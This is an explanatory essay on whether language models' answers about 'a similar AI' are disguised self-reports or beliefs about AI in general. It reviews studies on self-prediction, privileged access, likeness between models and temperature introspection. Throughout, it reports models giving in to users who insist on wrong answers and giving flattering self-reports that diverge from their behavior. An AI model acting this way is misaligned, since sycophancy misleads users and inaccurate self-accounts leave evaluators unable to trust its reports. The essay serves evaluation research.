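# What language models' answers about "a similar AI" measure: self-report or belief about AI in general

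## What is a model asked when it is asked about "a similar AI"?

Researchers sometimes ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what it would do in a given situation. They do this because behavioral tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet in use, and some situations are expensive or awkward to stage. But the model's answer may be too flattering. One remedy, borrowed from surveys of people, is to ask what somebody else would do, which for a language model means asking about "a similar AI".

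A model can be asked, "How often would you give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer?" or "How often would a similar AI give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer?" Both questions describe the same situation and the same behavior, which researchers call sycophancy, and differ only in their subject. If a model answers 0% about itself and 30% about the similar AI, is the 30% a self-report or a belief about AI in general?

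The 0% is a *self-report*, a model's answer to a question about its own behavior, traits or values. The 30% is the answer to a *third-person question*, in which a researcher tries to learn about a model by asking it what some other AI would do. Researchers ask indirectly because of *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The term comes from research on people. Applied to a model, it describes a skew in the answers and does not imply that the model wants to be liked.

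The 30% could be any of these:

1. **A self-report in disguise.** The model has some usable information to the effect that it gives in about 30% of the time. A question about "you" brings in the flattering lean, which pushes the answer down to 0%. A question about another AI doesn't, and the real figure comes out.
2. **An estimate for AI assistants in general.** The model learned from a great deal of text, some of it about chatbots that cave in to users, and 30% is a fair summary of that text. The model would give the same figure if its own behavior were completely different.
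3. **An estimate for others that uses the model itself as the example.** The model starts from its own tendency, as the nearest case to hand, and adjusts for how other AIs might differ. If its own rate is 20% and it takes other AIs to be somewhat worse, it could well arrive at 30%.

Which of these is right matters to an evaluator deciding whether to release the model. Suppose the model gives in 60% of the time, and AI assistants on average give in 30% of the time. If the model is estimating for AI assistants in general, 30% is a correct answer to her question, but it leads her to believe that the model gives in half as often as it does. A disguised self-report would be close to 60%. An estimate that starts from the model's own case would carry some information about that case, but she couldn't recover it without knowing how large the adjustment was.

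Comparing the 30% with the model's behavior may also fail to show whether the answer is a self-report or a belief about AI in general. If the model is a typical assistant, its own rate matches the general rate, so the answer looks right either way. Distinguishing the two requires tests designed for that purpose.

The model might never give in and also believe, correctly, that other AIs often do, so the gap between 0% and 30% doesn't prove that its 0% answer was self-flattering.

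There may also be no gap between the two answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models nearly this pair of questions. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, separately for each subject in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In their illustrative example, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% both when asked about "you" and when asked about "a capable AI assistant".

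That second wording, about AI assistants in general, is a *generic-subject question*, a kind of third-person question with no hint that the model should think of itself. Asking about "a similar AI" adds such a hint, and models can respond to it. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes a game-theory experiment in which the opponents were humans, "other AI models" or AIs "like you". Of 28 models, 21 consistently treated the kinds of opponent differently, and those 21 treated AIs "like you" as somewhat more rational than other AIs. The effect was moderate, and 13 of the 21 gave the same median answer for both kinds of AI. Still, a result with one wording may not hold for the other.

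### Where the method comes from

Researchers in marketing and other social sciences used third-person questions on people long before language models existed. *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (Fisher, 1993) reports three studies that compared direct questions about the respondent with indirect questions about other people. The indirect questions reduced social desirability bias on matters subject to social influence and had no significant effect on socially neutral ones. We would expect roughly this pattern if respondents give their own answer in both cases but stop adjusting it to look good when the question is about someone else. Respondents also attributed an undesirable trait to an out-group but not to an in-group, so their answers depend on who the other person is. Fisher took the results to support the view that people project their own beliefs and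 evaluations onto the person in the question. The method depends on that assumption and is still in use. The American Marketing Association's guide *proven and new survey techniques to obtain sensitive information from consumers* recommends indirect questions on the same grounds.

People's answers about themselves and about others can differ greatly. In a survey of U.S. households that Faunalytics summarizes in *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, 15.6% of the public said that low meat prices were more important than the well-being of farm animals, while 67.5% said that the average American thinks so. Because the respondents are a sample of Americans, either most of them were wrong about other Americans or many weren't candid about their own views. Faunalytics considers the second the likely explanation. This cross-check isn't available for a language model. One model is not a sample of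 the AI assistants it has to judge, so 0% for itself and 30% for the others can both be true.

### Do language models flatter themselves?

The standard early demonstration is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024). They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, and varied how many items a model saw at once. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. As the batches grew, the answers moved toward the traits that people admire. When the batch size rose from one item to twenty, GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores, which is a large change. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking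 a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five items. Negating the items cut the shift by roughly half, so a habit of agreeing with any statement can't explain all of it.

Those models are old, but later work has found similar results, with complications. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used the same contrast on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models from 2024, each playing a random member of the public, gave healthier answers in 14 of 16 comparisons when they saw the whole questionnaire. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt changes other things too, so recognizing a test may not be the whole cause. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told nine models to answer honestly and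 then to make the best possible impression. The two sets of answers differed a lot on ordinary rating scales and much less when the models had to compare two equally desirable statements. These models were answering as invented people, so the result is better evidence of how easily a questionnaire can be answered flatteringly than of how much a model flatters itself.

None of these experiments compares the models' answers with what the models do. Andric (2025) tried to make that comparison in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*. On average, 24 models rated themselves at 77.5% on a scale of altruism and picked the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. I would not rely on the exact size of that gap, because one figure is a rescaled questionnaire score and the other is a share of choices, and in the forced choices the models were advising a friend.

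A worse problem than flattery is that a model's self-report might contain no accurate information for flattery to hide. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about habits typical of language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses. This tested whether, for example, models that call themselves more cautious than others also strike people as more cautious. The correlation between self-reports and ratings averaged only 0.09 across five traits and was slightly negative for caution. This could happen if some models flatter themselves more than others, but not if all do so equally, since that would shift every score together and leave the models' ranking unchanged. It could also happen if models don't know how they behave, and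 asking them in the third person would not fix that.

Asking about "a similar AI" may not fully remove flattery either, because models can also judge others too favorably. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models to judge the motives of a physician who reports a colleague's billing fraud. The models attributed more concern for others to the physician than human respondents did, and less self-interest and intent to harm. They were not always more generous, since Google's Gemma 4 12B rated a physician who kept silent as less caring than people did. Still, the models' answers leaned favorable even though they were judging a human stranger.

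### Checking a prediction against behavior

Researchers can test whether a model has accurate information about itself through *self-prediction*, in which the model predicts its own behavior and the researcher compares the prediction with what the model then does. The simplest version concerns a single response. In *Looking Inward*, for example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an even or an odd number, then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and checked the number.

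A tendency such as giving in to users takes more work, because the model has to predict a rate. Blandfort and Pawar divide each test into *conditions*, or kinds of situation, and measure the rate in each one. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of history questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and that it predicted 0%, 10% and 20%. The pattern is exactly right, so the correlation between predicted and measured rates is 1. But the predicted level is too low. The *signed bias*, the average of predicted minus measured rate, is −20 percentage points, and the minus sign means understatement. A model that predicted 30% for every subject would have a signed bias of zero, but its predictions wouldn't show where it is likely to give in. Blandfort and Pawar score such a constant prediction as zero on correlation. A single figure like the 30% can't show both the level, which is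 mostly what flattery affects, and the pattern, which reflects knowledge of when the behavior occurs.

A model might forecast its own behavior well using only common knowledge. Anyone who has used a few chatbots could guess that they give in more readily on obscure questions than on simple sums, and might be right about a model they have never seen. Researchers therefore compare self-prediction with *cross-prediction*, in which one model forecasts another model's behavior and is checked in the same way. They are looking for *privileged access*, which is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Binder and colleagues reported that, on simple tasks, models they had trained to predict themselves did so better than other models trained on the same facts could predict them.

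Even if that result holds up, it doesn't establish that a model asked about "a similar AI" will use the same information, or that the 30% is therefore about the model. Knowing her exact salary doesn't determine how a nurse will answer when someone asks her what nurses earn. She may quote a figure from the newspaper, estimate from her own pay, or give her own pay as typical.

Fisher's account depends on human respondents having beliefs of their own and projecting them when asked about someone else. Self-prediction experiments provide evidence about whether a model has anything to project, but not about whether it does so when asked about another AI. A model could predict itself well and still answer the third-person question entirely from what it has learned about AI assistants in general.

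## What did the first experiments on self-prediction find?

By 2024 researchers had asked language models to predict their own outputs. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did this somewhat well. Binder and colleagues added the comparison with cross-prediction in an October 2024 preprint, published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The claim that language models have privileged access to their own behavior comes mainly from this work.

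### What the models had to predict

Binder and colleagues say that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't qualify, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't either, even when GPT-4o says it, because the fact is likely in its training data or instructions. The definition only rules out certain sources of information. It doesn't specify how the model gets at the fact or require anything like awareness.

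One item in the experiments uses the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". The researchers give the model this prompt and record its answer. In a separate conversation, without showing it that answer, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it were given this prompt. The correct prediction is "o" if the model answered "Togo" and "e" if it answered "Nepal". Both countries are reasonable continuations, so general knowledge about countries isn't enough to predict the letter, which depends on the country this particular model would name.

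The researchers asked for the second character of the country's name instead of the country itself because a model asked "What would you answer to this prompt?" could ignore the hypothetical part and just answer the prompt. It would be right every time without having predicted anything. Answering "Togo" doesn't work when the question asks for the answer's second character. The researchers also didn't let the models write out their reasoning first, because a model that had written "Togo" could read off the "o".

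Other questions asked whether a number in the answer would be even or odd, whether the answer would start with a vowel, or whether the model would pick one of two named options in a multiple-choice test. A few questions were closer to values. The model would see a business decision, such as whether to raise prices, and predict whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

Most of these questions have no flattering answer. For example, a model looks no better for naming a country whose second letter is "o". The experiments therefore test whether a model has usable information about itself when social desirability bias can hardly affect its answers, and they show little about what happens when it does.

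### Two models trained on the same facts

In the comparison where Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, is the one to be predicted, the researchers record its answers on six kinds of task. They turn these into about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, such as the question about the second character with the answer "o". They then *finetune* Llama (train it further) on these pairs and call the resulting model M1.

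Next they finetune OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about M1's behavior, and call the result M2. They use M1's answers instead of the original Llama's because finetuning slightly changed Llama's behavior. This should help GPT-4o a little, since its examples come from the exact model it has to predict. Finally, both models predict M1's behavior on six kinds of task that neither model was trained on. These include sequences of animals instead of the countries used in training, and choices about short-term gain instead of wealth.

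If the examples contained all the information that M1 uses, GPT-4o should do about as well as M1, or better, since it was generally the more capable model. The researchers also swapped the roles and tried other pairs:

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of another model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
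| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A difference in general ability could explain only one of these two results. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than other models predicted it, and it had no advantage on the kinds of task that had been part of the training.

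To check whether GPT-4o simply needed more examples of Llama's behavior, Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama rose from 30.8% to 35.2% at 10,000 examples and then stopped rising. These figures are slightly higher than those of the main comparison but still far below Llama's 48.5%.

So more examples of the same kind don't close the gap, though better evidence might. The definition gives the outside model all of M1's training data, but in the experiment it has only a sample of M1's answers. The researchers assume that the sample is roughly equivalent to the training data for this purpose, and they acknowledge that one model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the data. Song and colleagues raise a different objection, that models predict similar models better and no model is more similar to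 M1 than M1 itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also summarizes this objection.

### Predictions that follow the model's behavior

Two further experiments tested whether the trained models had learned more than a fixed description of themselves.

One experiment measured *calibration*, or how closely the frequencies a model predicts for its answers match the actual ones. Suppose a model, asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average distance between predicted and actual frequencies. For Llama, the distance was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after training on its own behavior. GPT-4o, trained on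 Llama's behavior, was off by 21.3 points.

The improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the model's most likely answer to each prompt. A model that had learned only from these examples would have no basis for predicting how often it gives its second choice.

But this result was most uneven on the questions a safety evaluator would care about most. When GPT-4o predicted whether it would make wealth-seeking or short-sighted choices, it was off by 6.9 points, compared with 42.4 for the other model. Llama was off by 25.3 points when it predicted the same sort of choice, while the other model was off by only 19.5. Training did not improve Llama's calibration on these questions, since it had been off by 24.8 points beforehand.

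The other experiment changed a model's behavior after it had learned to predict itself. The researchers finetuned the self-trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about hypothetical behavior. The finetuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its own answers to those.

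After the extra finetuning, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. For the questions about wealth-seeking and similar choices, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. If GPT-4o had memorized facts about itself during the earlier training, it should have kept describing the old behavior. The researchers also adjusted the test set in case the extra finetuning had just made GPT-4o more predictable, and the first two figures barely changed, to 36.3% and 21.3%.

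GPT-4 gave similar results, but Llama and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. When Llama had to predict whether its choice would be among certain options, its predictions matched its old behavior 69.6% of the time and its new behavior 30.4% of the time. With more than about 1,000 of the new examples, the models began to lose the ability to predict themselves.

### How a model might do it

Binder and colleagues propose that models predict their own behavior by *self-simulation*. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its response to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". On this account, before writing anything, the model computes internally that it would continue with "Fuji", then works out the second character of that word. It then outputs "u".

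This would explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behavior. After the second finetuning, the model would internally compute its new answer and report a property of that answer. The same mechanism would also explain why a model has trouble predicting a different model's answers. GPT-4o would have trouble predicting what Llama would say about Mount Fuji because it can compute its own answer but can't run Llama.

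The accuracy figures fit this account but don't establish it. A model that bases its prediction on a response it has only begun to compute should predict the beginning of that response best. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first character of its answers with 58.4% accuracy, the second with 49.3% and the third with 38.7%. Accuracy for whole words fell more steeply, from 61.6% for the first word to 15.1% for the second and 8.6% for the third. But later words are harder to guess by any method, because each depends on the ones before it. The researchers call self-simulation a speculation, and they didn't look inside the models to test it.

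If the account is right, the models' success requires less self-knowledge than the word "introspection" suggests. Someone asked for the last letter of Australia's capital may think "Sydney" and say "y". The letter is wrong, but it correctly predicts the last letter of the answer she would have given if asked to name the capital, and she needed no beliefs about herself to produce it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this point about language models. The simulated response gives the model information that an observer can't get from the prompt, but the model extracts the property from an ordinary computation and doesn't need to represent that computation.

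Self-simulation also needs a particular prompt, which a question like "How often would you give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer?" doesn't supply. To answer it by simulation, a model would have to run through many imagined conversations and count how often it gave in, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model can do that in one step. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with newer models and 30,000 items and also found large gains in predicting single responses. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 45.8% to 73.6% on kinds of behavior that weren't in its training. Blandfort and Pawar present this under the heading "Self-simulation is not self-knowledge", because a model can predict single responses well without describing its general tendencies well.

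### Where self-prediction failed

Before they were trained on their own behavior, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, Llama 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. They would have scored roughly the same by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. After the training, they reached 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%.

Part of that rise may come from models learning to answer the question at all, rather than from self-knowledge. The untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for example by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong prediction.

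For an evaluator who asks a released model about itself, the results from the untrained models matter more than those from the trained ones, because a released model is like the untrained ones. The untrained models showed very little self-knowledge. Averaged over all tasks, untrained Llama's predictions about itself matched its own behavior 30% of the time and the behavior of the three other models 22% to 24% of the time. Untrained GPT-4o's predictions about itself described the other models almost as well as they described GPT-4o, matching its own behavior 31% of the time and that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 28% to 30% of the time.

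*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found similar results for later models, which did poorly on a range of tasks that required them to predict their own outputs. Larger or more capable models often did no better. A model can fail such a task either by mispredicting its response or by overlooking that the question calls for a prediction and responding to the quoted prompt as if a user had just sent it.

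Training didn't help with everything either. On properties that depend on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story or the sentiment of a film review, most models did no better than always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model can't simulate that much text before it starts writing. They left these properties out of the main comparison, reasoning that there is no advantage to measure where a model can't predict itself at all. The reported advantage therefore applies to a selected group of easy properties.

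The skill also did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 before the training. Its score improved clearly, from 0.26 to 0.41, on one task, which asks the model to predict its own output.

Self-prediction training did not significantly improve GPT-4o's ability to predict its own sycophancy. In one test, the model saw a multiple-choice question with its own answer and had to predict whether it would change that answer if the user said it was wrong and asked "Are you sure?" This failure is the most relevant to questions about "a similar AI", because a model might claim a rate of 0% for itself and 30% for others in nearly the same situation. The training also did not significantly improve GPT-4o's predictions of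 whether a user's stated opinion had swayed it, or whether its answer to a question would be correct. All scores on these yes-or-no questions, with and without the training, were between 47% and 55%.

The study therefore offers evidence that models have privileged access when they predict the second letter of a country's name, but it offers no such evidence for the tendency an evaluator would want to ask about. Later researchers have tested such tendencies more thoroughly.

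### "You" and "another model"

Binder and colleagues compared how well two models predict the same target. They did not compare questions about "you" with questions about someone else, and they never asked a model what "a similar AI" would do. Even the cross-trained models received questions about "you". When GPT-4o was learning to predict Llama, the question was still about the second character of "your response", but the correct answer came from Llama's response.

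In the published version, Binder and colleagues checked for one pair of models, GPT-4o predicting GPT-4, whether the word "you" in the training questions had confused GPT-4o and lowered its accuracy. When they replaced "you" with "another model", its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%. GPT-4's accuracy on itself was 48.6%, so the wording explains almost none of the gap for this pair.

The appendix of the published version has more suggestive figures, which show how well each model's predictions match every other model's behavior, averaged over all tasks. After GPT-4o was trained on thousands of examples of Llama's behavior, its predictions matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. Llama, trained to predict GPT-4o, matched GPT-4o 37% of the time and itself 45% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to predict GPT-4, matched GPT-4 38% of the time and itself 47% of the time.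 In each case, the model's predictions matched its own behavior best, even though it had been trained to predict another model.

Self-simulation would produce this pattern. A model that can't run Llama could simulate its own answer instead, take its second character, and adjust only a little for what it has learned about Llama. In that case, a question about another AI would elicit something close to a self-report, as long as it included a specific prompt. But these questions used the word "you", which may have shifted the models' predictions back toward their own behavior.

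The check with "another model" could have distinguished between these explanations. For that wording, Binder and colleagues report how often GPT-4o's predictions matched GPT-4's behavior, but not how often they matched GPT-4o's own. Even the missing figure would have come from a model with thousands of examples of the other AI, whereas a model asked about "a similar AI" has none and might rely more heavily on its own case or on what it has read about chatbots.

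## Does the self-prediction advantage show privileged access or only likeness?

A model could predict other models by assuming they would answer as it would. Suppose it agrees with a closely related model on 90% of prompts and with an unrelated model on 50%. If it always predicted its own answer, it would score 100% on itself, 90% on the related model and 50% on the unrelated one. A researcher who tested it only on itself and the unrelated model would find a self-prediction advantage of 50 percentage points. Using the related model for comparison would reduce the measured advantage to 10 points.

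In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar their models already were. Those models came from different companies or generations, so none had to predict a near-copy of itself. We should therefore expect some self-prediction advantage even without privileged access. An advantage that remained with a more similar model would be stronger evidence of privileged access.

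### Judgments about language

Grammar suits this test because researchers can measure a model's preference in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so for the sentences "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep", a researcher can compute log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence) without asking the model anything. This difference is the model's *direct preference*, and it is positive when the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. The researcher can also ask, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", which gives the *stated preference*.

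Song and colleagues did this with 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None received training in self-prediction. The researchers used eight wordings of the question and averaged over both orders of the answer options in case a model favored one position.

They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. The difference between the two correlations, the *own-model advantage*, measures how much better a model's answers fit its own behavior than that of other models. They kept only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because when every model judges a pair alike, an answer can't be traced to one model's preference.

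To control for likeness, the researchers first sorted the pairs of models by origin. The closest pairs were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points, followed by versions with and without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant, then other members of the same family, and finally unrelated models. They also measured likeness separately by correlating the two models' direct preferences, which doesn't require asking either model a question.

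A model's stated preferences did not correlate with its own direct preferences significantly better, in the statistical sense, than with those of related models. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03. All the correlations were low, never exceeding 0.25 even within a single model.

Measuring likeness gave a similar result. A model's stated preferences fitted another model's direct preferences better when the two models were more alike. Once the researchers held likeness constant, pairing a model with itself did not improve the fit. Relative to what their likeness predicted, pairs from the same family and unrelated pairs scored about 0.05 higher than self-pairs.

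This last result matters more than the missing benefit, because a model that did draw on its own preferences might not show a benefit either. Suppose a model's stated preferences were its direct preferences plus random noise, and the two correlated at 0.2. Its stated preferences would then correlate with another model's direct preferences at about 0.2 times the likeness between the two models, which is 0.16 for a likeness of 0.8 and 0.1 for a likeness of 0.5. The model's likeness to itself is 1, so its correlation of 0.2 with its own direct preferences fits the same rule. A regression that controls for likeness would therefore find no extra benefit when a model is paired with itself.

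But the self-pairs fell below what their likeness predicted. We would expect this if the stated preferences came from knowledge of English that most models share. The preferences peculiar to a model make it more like itself than like any other model, but they wouldn't show up in answers drawn from that shared knowledge.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues gave the models the start of a text and two candidate next words. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences have no correct answer, so the models had less reason to agree with one another and their own preferences could show more clearly. The researchers again found no same-model effect, even when they restricted either experiment to the large models. The models answered accurately where there was a correct answer, so the result wasn't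 simply due to their misunderstanding the questions.

The objection is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't prove that likeness explains the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. Song and colleagues didn't repeat the finetuning with near-copies, and they acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result. Their questions also differ from a request for a self-report. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model that answers it from shared knowledge has answered it properly. A question about AI assistants in general also doesn't require the model to consult its own case.

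Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But the other models always came from outside the model's family, so likeness could account for the difference. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither privileged access nor likeness gave a visible advantage on that task over an outsider trained on the same examples.

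### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A related dispute concerns *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives "gray" a probability of 80% and "large" 20% at temperature 1, "gray" rises to 94% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 67% at temperature 2.

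In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) chose temperature because people have no such setting, so a model can't answer by imitating what people write about themselves. They contrast this with a description Google's Gemini gave of how it wrote a poem about elephants. Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it can't do. The description probably came from human accounts of writing poetry.

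Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. A high temperature makes a model's text stranger. If the model reads its own strange text and concludes that its temperature is high, the temperature has caused the report through the text. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but they present it as an illustration and don't claim to have measured how reliably models can do it. In their examples, Gemini usually denied having a temperature when asked directly. When the prompt told it that it had one, it answered correctly at a low temperature and incorrectly at a high temperature.

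Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

Under one proposed definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. A model that works out its temperature from its own text fails this test, because an outsider can read the same text.

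In their first experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether models report the temperature at all or only the style of the text. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers tried every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each prompt three times at each setting.

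Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second experiment used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging them:

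| Kind of judgment | Who judges the temperature | What the judge has |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response | Its instructions and the sentence it has just written |
| Within-model prediction | The same model, in a separate conversation | A description of the instructions, and the sentence, labeled as the work of an LLM |
| Across-model prediction | A different model, in a separate conversation | The same description and sentence |

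If a model had privileged access to its temperature, self-reflection should have been the most accurate. It was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and neither did better than random guessing. Within-model prediction was no more accurate than across-model prediction either, so having written the text didn't help a model judge it.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models relied on general knowledge about what high-temperature and low-temperature text looks like. Comparing self-reflection with within-model prediction also resembles comparing a self-report with a third-person question, since the same model judges the same sentence, once as its own and once as the work of an unnamed LLM. But the comparison isn't clean, because in self-reflection the model wrote its judgment at the same temperature as the sentence, while the separate judgments all used a temperature of 0. A high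 temperature can garble the model's answer.

Temperature is also an unfavorable test case for privileged access. The software applies it to the probabilities after the model has computed them, so nothing inside the model has to reflect the setting until the resulting text comes back as input. A tendency to give in to users, by contrast, results from the model's parameters, which the model uses to produce every answer, including answers about that tendency. The temperature experiments show that a plausible self-report can come entirely from public evidence, but not that every self-report does.

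### A stricter definition of privileged access

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, build on this criticism. They say that a model has *strict privileged access* to a quantity if it meets both of these conditions:

1. An outside observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity.
2. The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it.

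An earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues shows why the first condition matters. They gave models example sentences with labels computed from the models' own *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, which seemed to require access to the activations. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that simple classifiers with access only to the input words could predict labels of this kind as well as the models did. It also reports that when labels were built to have no connection to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

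Aoki and colleagues designed a task in which the text is uninformative. A model must repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and receives a score each time. The score comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property such as positive or negative sentiment from the model's activations. The researchers tell the model to get the score as high as possible, but not what it measures. Since the sentence stays the same, the model can raise the score only by changing its activations. The researchers ran the task with scores that rewarded positive or negative sentiment and with random scores. They also used sentences about moral acceptability and factual truth.

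The 120 comparisons covered four open models, three sets of sentences and five depths in the network. Half compared the probe's readings and half compared the models' own judgments of the sentence. In 45 comparisons, the final result differed significantly in the direction that the scores rewarded. But 24 of these came from the sentiment sentences, and the effects were small, with the probe's readings shifting by less than half a standard deviation. Qwen3-8B produced 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B produced only 6. In the middle of the network, the readings for sentiment rose over the 50 turns even when the scores were random.

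The experiment tests whether models can control their activations, which is harder than reporting on them, and Aoki and colleagues note that failing it doesn't rule out the ability. Their definition is more useful here than their result because it shows what is unclear about self-prediction. If a model predicts how it would continue "Laos, Peru, Fiji" by simulating itself, the prediction seems to meet both conditions, since the prompt alone doesn't show whether the model would name Togo or Nepal. But a near-copy given only the prompt could find the answer by computing its own continuation. Whether the answer is privileged therefore depends on whether near-copies count as outside observers.

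The definition based on the amount of computation gives a more definite answer. Under that definition, predicting a single response by self-simulation is not introspection, however accurate the prediction is. An outsider with access to the model can run the prompt, which takes no more computation than having the model simulate its response.

### Modeling oneself without awareness

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling other models. He attributes this advantage to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, the concepts and groupings that a model forms in training. But he holds that none of this shows that models are aware of their own processing.

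For example, one model might treat "Laos, Peru, Fiji" as a list of countries with four-letter names and continue with "Togo". Another might treat it as a list of arbitrary countries and continue with "Nepal". When the first model predicts its own answer, it groups the names in the same way and arrives at "Togo". It does not need to represent that it groups countries by the length of their names. A closely related model that has learned the same grouping will also tend to predict "Togo", while a model that groups the names differently will tend to predict the first model's answer incorrectly.

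Lindsey could expect much the same pattern of results as Song and colleagues and still disagree with them about whether to call it privileged access. He counts a model's use of its own abstractions as such access, while they require an advantage beyond what likeness predicts. His account is an interpretation of earlier results, and he did not run an experiment to distinguish it from an explanation based on likeness. The grammar results also fit his account poorly in one respect, because the models' stated judgments matched their own direct preferences no better than they matched those of related models.

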